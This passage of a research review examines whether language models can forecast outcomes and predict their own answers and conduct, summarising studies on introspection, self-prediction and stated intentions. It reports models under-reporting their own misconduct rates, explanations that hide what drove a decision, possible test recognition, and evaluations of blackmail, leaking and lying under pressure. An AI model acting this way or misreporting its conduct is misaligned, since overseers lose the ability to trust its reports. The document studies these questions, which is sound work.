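Memorised results do not seem to explain this, because the correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 was less accurate about the sizes of the effects, which it overestimated by a factor of about two, although taz's *Der berechenbare Mensch* notes that human forecasters overestimated them too. Correlations were also lower, but still comparable with experts', on 606 effects from 15 "megastudies", which test many treatments at once. A campaign could therefore use such a model to choose which of two messages to test first, but not to estimate how many votes the message would win.

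A model can predict an effect on people's opinions reasonably well while being badly wrong about the opinions themselves. Suppose 40% of people support a policy, and 45% of those who read an argument for it do. A model that predicts 70% and 80% overestimates support by at least 30 points in both groups, but it correctly predicts that the argument increases support, though by 10 points instead of 5.

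Errors don't cancel in this way in surveys, and newer models still have trouble predicting survey answers. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the Pew Research Center used Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simulated twin of every respondent in three surveys, with samples of 3,398 to 6,700 people. The twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal.

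Training on past experiments helps language models predict the results of new ones. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies outside the training data, the best model's predictions were 36% closer to the real distribution of answers.

The same pattern appears in predictions about AI research. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would perform better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even with a tool for finding relevant papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reported that small models fine-tuned on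 past comparisons matched or beat frontier models. That study covered only language-processing research and took its outcome data from public leaderboards, which contain some errors.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses over 2,600 records of real experiments on training and running AI models instead of leaderboards. Models received lessons from earlier experiments and ranked changes they had not seen tried. The lessons raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27 within the same research setting. Across 13 models, adding such lessons could help more than switching to another model or allowing more reasoning. A model's general knowledge of research papers is apparently a poor substitute for records of similar experiments.

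### Why conditional forecasts are harder to check

A forecast of the form "if X happens, will Y happen?" can be scored only if X happens. Prediction markets that offer such bets have to refund everyone if X doesn't happen. Evidence about the accuracy of these forecasts therefore comes mostly from likely conditions, with very little from unlikely ones.

Suppose a model answers 200 conditional questions. In 100 of them the condition has an 80% chance of happening, and in the other 100 it has a 5% chance. The model's average Brier loss is 0.10 on the first group and 0.30 on the second, which is worse than answering 50% every time. About 80 questions from the first group and 5 from the second will become scorable, so the measured loss is

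(80 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.30) / 85 ≈ 0.11

The average over all 200 questions is 0.20. The model looks reliable on this test, but it gets wrong the kind of question that someone considering an unusual policy would need answered.

Even a perfect score would not show that the model can predict the effect of a decision. In the earlier audit example, a model that answers 17% gets the best expected score on the firms that inspectors audited, but a government deciding whether to audit every firm needs the answer 12.5%.

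Good results on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that FRI tested this around 2025 and found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, as if they had partly misunderstood the task. Experts at FRI expected gradual improvement but still thought AI systems were behind top superforecasters on these questions. They are preparing a new test with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game as often as they need, change one thing and play on, so they can observe what happens both with and without the condition. With real events, this is possible only in a randomised experiment, and it is not yet known how well results from a game apply to them.

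### Consistency checks

Forecasts that nobody can score yet can still contradict one another. Suppose a model gives these answers about the coming year:

| Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|
| The central bank raises its rate | 0.40 |
| Unemployment rises, if the bank raises its rate | 0.50 |
| Unemployment rises, if it does not | 0.40 |
| Unemployment rises | 0.30 |
| The bank raises its rate and unemployment rises | 0.35 |

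The first two answers imply that both events happen with probability 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, not 0.35. The first three imply that unemployment rises with probability 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.44, not 0.30. The model also assigns a higher probability to both events happening than to unemployment rising at all, which cannot be correct.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns ten rules of this kind into an automatic test. One of its measures treats the probabilities as prices and calculates the profit a trader could guarantee. Here a trader could sell a $1 bet on both events for 35 cents and buy a $1 bet on unemployment rising for 30 cents. If both events happen, the payouts cancel, and if only unemployment rises, the trader collects an extra dollar. The trader therefore makes at least 5 cents.

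Researchers tested models from 2024 and found that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, including the one that links a conditional probability to the probability that both events happen, but consistency on other rules was only weakly related to accuracy. Consistency checks give an immediate result even for distant events, and the researchers have published 3,000 of them on questions that resolve in 2028.

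But consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. Changing the last two answers in the table to 0.44 and 0.20 removes every contradiction, but if unemployment rises after only 10% of rate increases, the forecast of 0.50 is still badly wrong. The rules relate the answers to each other, not to the economy. They also don't show which answer to change, since raising the 0.50 to 0.875 would reconcile it with the original 0.35 just as well. That may be why an attempt at automatic repair failed. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted a model's answers until they obeyed chosen rules. Its forecasts became more consistent on those rules but not on others, and were no more accurate.

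## Can a model predict its own answers better than an outsider can?

A model's predictions about its own answers are easy to score, because the researcher can ask the model the question and compare its answer with the prediction. But a correct prediction isn't evidence of privileged access if an outsider could have made it, as anyone could in predicting that a capable model will name Paris as the capital of France. To show privileged access, a model has to predict its own answers better than an outsider with the same record of its behaviour can.

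### Early evidence from trivia questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate their chance of answering a trivia question correctly before they answered it. The training target was the share of correct answers among 30 sampled for each question. The largest model's estimates were well calibrated on new trivia questions. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it estimated an 18% chance of answering correctly, which rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the subject preceded the question. Its calibration was often poor on other kinds of task.

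A model could do well on this test just by learning which questions are hard for everyone, so Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture but different pre-training text. On questions that only model A could answer, A's average estimate was 46% and B's was 41%. On questions that only B could answer, B's was 48% and A's was 41%. The estimates therefore contained a little information specific to each model. The researchers also trained each model on the other's record. B learned to predict its own successes somewhat better than A learned to predict them, but A predicted its own no better than B did.

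### Training a model to predict itself

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) applied the same cross-training idea to larger models and many more kinds of question. They gave a model an ordinary prompt and recorded its answer. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to predict some property of the answer it would give to that prompt. For example, one model continued "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd", so the correct prediction for the second character was "i". Other questions asked whether the model would continue a number sequence with an odd or even number, or whether its business advice would favour making more money.

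The researchers had the model predict a property of its answer because a model asked "what would you output?" could ignore the hypothetical and answer the prompt. They also required the model to make its prediction without writing out any reasoning first.

They then fine-tuned Llama 70B on 30,000 examples of these questions, with the correct answers taken from its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about Llama. Because fine-tuning had slightly changed how Llama answers, they trained and tested GPT-4o on the behaviour of the fine-tuned version. The test used new datasets but the same properties, so a model trained to predict the second character of Wikipedia completions might have to predict the second character of the next animal in a list. The researchers also ran the experiment with the roles reversed.

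| Model making the prediction | Accuracy in predicting Llama 70B | Accuracy in predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Llama predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. General ability cannot explain the result, because each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had an advantage of less than one point in predicting its own answers.

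The models needed this fine-tuning to predict themselves well. Binder and colleagues report that models without it predicted their own answers about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer to each type of question. They also report that, except for Llama's, these models' predictions did not match their own behaviour much better than they matched other models' behaviour.

Two further results, the first about calibration, suggest that the trained models had learned more than a list of facts about themselves. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character with probability 70%. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, not how often it gave others. Even so, on lists of animals, self-trained Llama's probabilities were off by 8.7 points on average, compared with 23.0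 without training and 21.3 after cross-training. Llama improved less on other properties.

In the second test, the researchers changed the model's behaviour. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ordinary prompts, none of which asked the model about itself. This also changed its answers to other prompts. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. A model repeating what it had memorised about itself in the first round of training would have predicted the old answers more often.

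Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally and then reads off the property it was asked about. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", it might arrive at "Fuji" and then report "u". This would explain why the method failed on longer outputs, since a model can plausibly work out one word before it starts writing, but not a whole film review. When models had to predict the sentiment of a review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of their response, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

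Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they themselves would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. The training did not consistently improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge either. The researchers acknowledge that the successful tasks have little practical use, because anyone who wants to know how a model will complete a sentence can run it.

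### Is the advantage only similarity?

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) argues that a model may predict itself well simply because it resembles itself. Suppose a second model, trained in the same way as Llama but from a different random starting point, gives the same answer as Llama to 90 questions out of 100, and GPT-4o gives the same answer to 50. If both predict Llama's answers by reporting their own, the second model beats GPT-4o by 40 percentage points without any access to Llama's internal workings. No model resembles Llama more than Llama does, so if Llama predicts its own answers better than GPT-4o does, that could also be due to resemblance.

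To control for this, the researchers tested 21 open models, including versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in their random starting point. They used pairs of sentences in which one was grammatical and the other was not. A model's actual preference between two sentences can be calculated from the probabilities it assigns to them:

log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured each reply. If a model has privileged access, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities more closely than they match a very similar model's.

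A model's stated preferences fitted the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but being the same model added nothing beyond that similarity. The correlation between a model's stated preferences and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where no correct answer could make all the models agree.

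This doesn't refute the earlier result, because Song and colleagues didn't train the models in self-prediction, which Binder and colleagues had found necessary. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger, closed models might behave differently. But their objection applies to the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, which come from different families.

Similarity explains the test with changed behaviour less convincingly. GPT-4o was very similar before and after the extra fine-tuning, yet the predictions followed the later version's behaviour. Binder and colleagues argue that another model trained on the same 1,000 answers would be unlikely to change in the same way. That is plausible for a model from another family, but a very similar model might well change in much the same way.

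### Modelling oneself and observing oneself

Even if a model can predict its own answers better than an outsider can, that would not show that it can observe its own processing. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions. Lindsey uses "self-modelling" for the ability to make statements about behaviour, such as "given this prompt, I would answer that", and reserves "introspection" for reports on a model's current internal state.

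An earlier study that Lindsey cites found that a model appeared to use separate mechanisms to recognise a familiar name and to retrieve facts about the person. Such a model can correctly report that it knows about someone without examining what it knows.

Lindsey's definition requires an introspective report to be accurate and to change if the internal state changes. The model must not be able to infer the state by reading its own earlier output. The report must also draw on an internal representation of the state, not merely express the state. For example, if researchers stimulate a network so that it tends to say "love" and then ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because that word has become likely.

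To test for introspection, Lindsey added activity patterns associated with particular concepts to Claude models while they were running, and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both 2025 models, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, often before they had written anything from which they could have inferred it.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) offer a simpler explanation, that the models notice something unusual without recognising it as an intervention. They added trials that pushed a model towards a concept through the prompt, without altering its internal activity. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when the instructions explained the difference. The researchers could not repeat the test on the Claude models, so it is unclear whether the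 explanation applies to them.

Self-modelling may be enough for someone who only wants accurate forecasts. If a model internally computes its answer and reports a property of it, the forecast is useful whether or not the model also represents that process. But success at this task is poor evidence that the model could report its goals or explain why it produced an answer.

### Predicting later words and later reasoning

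In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested self-prediction in newer models without fine-tuning them for it. In one of their four tasks, a model had to name the k-th word of the answer it would give to an open-ended question. Scores ranged from 38% to 60%, and Llama 3.3 70B scored highest. The difficulty depends heavily on k, since the first word of an answer is usually easier to guess than the tenth. The researchers give a range of 1 to 10 for k in the main text, but they write in an appendix that they used only 1 to 3.

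In another task, models had to forecast the conclusion of reasoning they had not yet done. The researchers wrote ethical dilemmas with two options and kept 196 on which three AI judges disagreed strongly. For each dilemma, they collected three sets of probabilities from the model: its immediate answer, its forecast of what it would conclude after reasoning step by step, and its average conclusion over ten actual attempts at reasoning. They then used KL divergence to measure how far the immediate answer and the forecast each were from the average conclusion.

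Suppose a model gives the first option 80% after reasoning. An immediate answer of 50% diverges from that conclusion by about 0.19, while a forecast of 70% diverges by only about 0.03. Naphade and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's forecasts were likewise closer to its conclusions than its immediate answers were, which they interpret as access to the model's longer-term behaviour.

Asking for a forecast may instead have led the model to analyse the dilemma more thoroughly. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-32B, the forecasting prompt spread the model's attention over more of the text. The researchers conjecture that this leads to a broader analysis, much as written reasoning would. If so, the forecast is closer to the conclusion because it is a better answer to the dilemma, and another model given the same prompt might predict that conclusion equally well.

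The other two tasks work backwards from an output. In the first, a model is given a text it wrote and several paraphrases of a prompt, and has to pick the one that produced the text. Most models scored between 36% and 47%, and Grok 4.1 Fast reached 61%. The paper's main text describes five candidates, so random guessing would score 20%, but the prompt in the appendix lists only three, which would raise that to 33%. With three candidates, the weaker scores are barely better than chance. In the second task, a model writes clues to a secret word and a fresh copy of the model tries to guess it. Every model scored above 90%, which leaves little room for differences between them.

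Overall, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. If there were no advantage, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that untrained models have little special knowledge of themselves, and newer models may be better at it. But the outside models were not trained on the behaviour they were predicting, and the researchers did not control for similarity between models. They also chose tasks on which models tend to answer differently, which prevents a model from succeeding by giving a standard answer but also puts outsiders at a disadvantage.

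### What a claim of privileged access must survive

For a fair comparison, the outsider needs the same evidence as the model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) met this condition by training two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer. Each was trained on data about itself and on data about the other, and a model trained on the other's data predicted the other's answers as well as the other did after training on the same data. Blandfort and Pawar found that a separate model, given a record of a model's past behaviour, predicted its later behaviour better than the model itself did.

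Researchers also have to check whether the answer can be predicted from the input alone. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models read short descriptions of actions and learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. A simple classifier that saw only the input words did at least as well as the models. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the meaning of the descriptions, the models did little better than always picking the more common label.

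The outsider should be as similar to the model as possible, but some of the most favourable evidence lacks this control. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from other families' models did, even when those models were stronger. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B was trained to describe its own internal features. With 0.8% of the training examples, it reached 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure, while Qwen3-8B, trained to describe the same Llama features, reached 24% to 66%. In both studies the outsiders came from other model families, so the advantage may be due to similarity between the explainer and the model being explained.

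In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. They compare a weaker definition to showing a patient a thermometer and asking whether they have a fever, which anyone else who can read the thermometer could answer too. In their experiment, models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their "temperature", a setting that controls how random their word choice is, was high or low. Models that had just written a "crazy" sentence nearly always answered "high", whatever the actual setting, and models were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were.

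The paper cites the result of Binder and colleagues as evidence of privileged access, but that result may not meet a strict reading of the paper's own definition. An outsider who can run Llama could give it the original prompt and read off the second character, with nearly perfect accuracy and about the same amount of computation. Self-prediction would have a clear advantage only where running the model is expensive, dangerous or impossible, and those situations usually involve long outputs, on which self-prediction failed.

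Finally, the prediction should change when the relevant fact about the model changes, even if the visible text stays the same. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) leaves open whether models can introspect and proposes training them on internal facts that researchers can check. For example, some models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Which expert ranked highest in layer 17 for the word "cat" is a definite fact that does not appear in the text. With 256 experts, a random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. Geiping updated the correct answers as training changed the model, because outdated ones would have taught it to guess from the text. The models learned to report several kinds of internal fact without losing other abilities. Training can therefore give a model usable information about its own processing,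 but knowing which expert handled a word is very different from knowing what the model would do in an unfamiliar situation.

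## Does a model's account of what it would do match what it does?

Developers want to know whether a model will give in to pressure, lie, refuse a request or break a rule, and how often. They rarely need to know the second letter of its next answer. A model can't find the rate of a behaviour by working out one answer in advance, because the rate depends on what it does in many situations.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares how models describe themselves in a questionnaire with how they behave. Human raters and an AI judge largely agreed on how guarded each model was (a correlation of 0.63), so the models differed in ways an observer could see. But the models' ratings of their own guardedness had a correlation of −0.14 with the human ratings. Self-rated verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote.

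*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found no consistent relationship between self-ratings and behaviour within individual models. For several traits, higher self-ratings went with less of the behaviour. The paper tested this within models because a model could know which of its own tendencies are strongest even if it compares itself badly with other models.

These descriptions may fit AI assistants in general even if they don't fit the models that produce them. To find out, researchers need to compare a model's account of itself with predictions that don't rely on that model.

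### Nine tests of conduct

Blandfort and Pawar's study compares what a model says it would do with what it does. Their sycophancy test measures how often a model gives up correct answers when the user objects. It uses 20 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. If the model gets 16 questions right in a subject and then abandons 4 of those answers, its rate for that subject is 25%. A good prediction identifies the subjects where the rate is high.

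For a self-report, the model reads a general description of the situation and states in how many cases out of 100 it would change its answer. For a more informed self-prediction, it sees each exam question in a subject with the user's objection and predicts its own reaction. The researchers average these predictions over the subject. They also ask both questions about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". They use 34 subjects to choose the best settings for each method and keep the other 23 for the final test.

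The other eight evaluations work in the same way. They measure:

- bias in decisions about loans, jobs and parole
- use of a forbidden tool under growing pressure
- choosing a wrong exam answer because it earns more points
- breaking an airline's rules when a customer keeps asking
- handing that customer over to a human
- lying under pressure
- blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die when the model's goals are under threat
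- plain accuracy on exam questions

The study covers nine models from six laboratories. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each appear twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning, so there are twelve entries in total.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with measured rates |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a general description | +0.04 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
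| Model given its own record in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 given the same record | +0.28 |
| Model asked about itself, shown the exact test items | +0.24 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, shown the exact items | +0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 |

Self-reports were almost useless for telling which situations were riskier. More information helped, but asking the model about itself rather than about AI agents in general did not. With the exact items, the general question did at least as well, since the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be chance.

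Averaging several models' answers cancels out some of their individual errors, which may explain part of why +0.35 is higher than +0.24. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These had a correlation of 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. The +0.53 depends on having already tested other models in the same conditions, so this method can't be used for a situation that nobody can test. Blandfort and Pawar use it as a reference point, and it shows that the rates followed a pattern that a good predictor could have found.

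Self-knowledge can only help where a model differs from the others. The researchers estimate the share of a model's reliable variation that is its own as

1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. It was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models find the same subjects hard, but about 0.97 for breaking airline rules. That left plenty for a model to know about itself, yet self-predictions with the exact items reached only +0.11 on the airline test.

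After the researchers removed whatever the other models' behaviour could explain, self-predictions made with the exact items still correlated at 0.12 with the measured rates. This small remainder might be self-knowledge, but it could also come from a careful reading of the questions, which another model could have done.

Larger models' self-reports did not clearly match their behaviour better than those of smaller models. On four tests with short exchanges, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was 0.02 higher for the three frontier models than for the smaller models (95% confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17). This interval is too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

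### A bias towards flattering answers

Asking models about themselves did consistently lower the misconduct rates they predicted. On the six evaluations where a high rate clearly means misconduct, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when the models were given the exact items. They predicted exam accuracy 7 points higher for themselves than for AI agents in general, so they were not simply giving lower numbers about themselves.

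This may be partly because models treat "would you?" as a question about policy. In a check on the six smaller models, 72% of self-reports were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about AI agents in general. Models tend to answer that they would not do such a thing when the question is about themselves, but to estimate how often it happens when the question is about AI agents in general.

Models more strongly denied that they would misbehave when the misconduct was described more explicitly. In the exam that awards extra points for a wrong answer, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted from a general description that it would take the points 75% of the time. When the description stated that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points, the model's prediction fell to zero.

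These models might be able to predict their true rates but deliberately misreport them. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. A model receives a list of behaviours and reports only how many of them it would show, not which ones. The difference between its counts for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives an implied rate for that behaviour. On the four evaluations where they tried this, the average correlation between implied and measured rates was zero. This suggests that models aren't withholding accurate predictions that they would give if their answers were deniable, although the researchers could not fully separate inability to predict from deliberate misreporting.

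Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI agents in general, with the exact items, as the best-calibrated question. On average it underestimated rates by 2 points, compared with 9 for the question about the model itself. But errors in opposite directions cancel in that average, and the typical error was about the same size for both questions, at 24 and 23 points. On the exam with extra points, models given the general description overestimated the rate for AI agents by 31 points, while their self-reports were only 2 points too low. Asking about AI agents instead of the model itself therefore does little to improve the estimate for one particular behaviour.

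### Training a model on its own record

If models lack a record of their own behaviour, a developer could train them on one. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on how often each had answered "yes" to various kinds of question. They then tested whether each model could predict, on new topics, how much more often it endorses a behaviour when endorsing it means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no".

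The training worked, but it also changed the quirk. The table gives correlations between each model's predictions and its behaviour.

| Model | Before training | After training, with new behaviour | After training, with old behaviour | Average change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
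| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

After training, Qwen's predictions matched the old model's behaviour better than the new model's, so anyone who checked them only against the training record would have overestimated how well Qwen predicts its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama's predictions also partly describe its behaviour before training, but by these figures they matched its new behaviour better than its old. In either case, a developer has to measure the behaviour again after training, and further training on the new record may change it again.

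The improvement hardly carried over to other behaviour. Gemma's self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.41, but the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of Gemma's, by 0.12, because training had made Gemma more like them. Only the remaining 0.29 can count as better self-knowledge, and Gemma showed no such gain on sycophancy or exam accuracy.

The researchers also tried the training method of Binder and colleagues, in which a model learns to predict properties of single answers. Llama's accuracy at that task rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its conduct barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest, but have not tested, that the network computes something about its next answer while it processes the prompt, so training only has to connect that information to a report. In their explanation, the network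 never computes a rate over many situations in one place, so training can only teach the rate as a separate fact.

### Long tasks and rare misconduct

The evidence is weakest for agentic behaviour, which matters most to safety. In the agentic tests, a model used tools over many steps but saw only the opening state before predicting what it would do. An airline conversation could run to 40 steps, so a poor prediction may show only that long interactions are hard to foresee. The airline results also rest on only seven conditions per model. The evidence is stronger for short exchanges, where the model saw everything that defined the condition. On four such tests, self-predictions made with the exact items had correlations between 0.26 and 0.43, as did predictions about AI agents in general.

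Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never misbehaved in the most serious tests, which covered blackmail, leaking and lethal inaction. This left no variation to predict, so the researchers excluded those results. They could not check whether the models behaved well because they had recognised the tests. The study therefore can't show whether these models would foresee their own rare failures.

Testing models in invented scenarios could not generally replace asking them what they would do. GPT-5.5 wrote new scenarios from the same general descriptions, and the researchers measured how each model behaved in them. The average correlation with the real tests was only 0.14. For blackmail and similar acts it was 0.56, much better than asking, but it fell to 0.27 when the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the exact prompts for those acts. The copied scenarios looked right but seldom recreated the pressure that led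 to misconduct.

### Predicting refusals

Models appear to do much better at predicting when they will refuse. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) showed four models 300 requests, each with two paraphrases, and asked whether they would refuse. The requests covered ten sensitive topics and ranged from safe to clearly harmful. Each model then received each request in a fresh conversation. The predictions were correct 95.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B.

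Many of these predictions were easy. A third of the requests were nominally borderline, but models refused only 0.3% of them. At the next level, "likely harmful", they refused 57%. If models always answer the safest requests and always refuse the clearly harmful ones, a simple rule that predicts refusal for the two most harmful levels and compliance for the rest is right about 93% of the time, without any knowledge of the particular model. Gondil did not compare the models' predictions with a rule like this or with another model's predictions, so their high accuracy is not evidence of privileged access.

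Models predicted their own refusals less accurately where their behaviour varied. On requests that a model usually but not always answered, Sonnet 4.5 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.2 66%. Llama predicted that it would refuse far more often than it did. The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. GPT-5.2's accuracy falls from 89% to 57% if only full refusals count, and not replies that decline one part of a request but help with another.

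The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. When Sonnet 4.5 gave the highest rating, which it did for 85% of requests, it was right 98.3% of the time. A developer could send the remaining requests to a human reviewer. This would not work with Llama, which was right only 76% of the time at the highest rating. With GPT-5.2, it would miss the 80% of errors that were given the highest rating.

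### Stated intentions

Personality questionnaires may predict behaviour poorly because their questions are too general. Even among people, broad traits such as agreeableness are only weakly related to particular actions, while the intention to do a specific thing predicts behaviour much better. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested questions about both broad traits and specific intentions on 11 models. A question about a specific intention might ask whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular gambling game.

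They ran each model under 54 combinations of randomness settings, system prompts and questionnaire versions. Then they checked whether a model that expressed a stronger intention or attitude behaved accordingly. They did this once with the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation, and once in separate conversations.

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
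| Reliable statements of confidence ("honesty") | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Going along with a group | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The broad personality questions predicted almost nothing in either arrangement. The specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do for people, but in some cases only while the model could still read its own answers. On conformity, models gave fairly similar self-reports in both arrangements, but their behaviour in one was unrelated to that in the other. Answering the questionnaire had apparently influenced the behaviour it was meant to predict, since models tend to adopt a policy they have just been asked to evaluate.

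The result for honesty held up better, although that test measured how reliably a model stated and revised its confidence, not whether it lied. For stereotypes, the relationship was stable but reversed. Models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers, so taking the stated intention at face value would be worse than ignoring it.

Kocielnik and colleagues also found that giving the models personas generally made their self-reports more consistent between conversations, but did not make their behaviour match those reports. Giving an assistant a cautious persona may therefore change how it describes itself without making it act more cautiously.

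### Explanations as evidence

A model can also reveal something about its future conduct by explaining a decision it has already made. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested how much such explanations help an observer. In one task, a model judges from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another model then predicts what the first would say about a similar patient who differs in at most two characteristics. It makes this prediction once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

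(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the explanation has provided 20% of the possible improvement (0.04/0.20). Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on health, business and ethics, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. It was highest for predictions of diabetes, at 43%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6%.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were seriously misleading, meaning that all five observing models predicted the wrong answer after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved and killed the men. Its explanation had not mentioned gender, so an observer who trusted the stated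 principle would have confidently predicted that it would stay on course again.

When a model from another family explained the same answer, observers still got 88% to 95% of the benefit, depending on the family of the model they were predicting. A model's own explanations therefore had only a small advantage. Mayne, Kang and colleagues note in their summary of the work that this advantage need not come from introspection, because a model may have learned some facts about itself during training. They also describe their datasets as only tangentially related to AI safety.

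### Why the results differ

A prediction can be useful without drawing on self-knowledge. Models seem to have a good deal of general knowledge about how AI assistants behave, and this is often enough to predict what a particular assistant will do. It can account for much of the accuracy on refusals and most of the benefit of explanations. Blandfort and Pawar's result was more negative partly because they tested what a model's own account adds to this general knowledge. On that question, the faithfulness study had a similar result, since an outsider could supply nearly all the benefit of a model's explanations.

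The tasks also differ in difficulty. A request for a bomb recipe is easy to distinguish from a question about history, and most assistants refuse the first and answer the second. It is much harder to predict whether a model will give in to a user's objection more often on one exam subject than on another, when the objection takes the same form in both. Models also had difficulty predicting refusals when the requests were borderline.

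Accuracy also depends on how much information the predictor has. A model predicting whether it will refuse sees the exact request and has to predict only one reply. The observers in the faithfulness study had more information, because they had seen how the model answered a nearly identical question. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, seeing the exact items was not enough for good predictions, but self-reports based on a general description were much less accurate.

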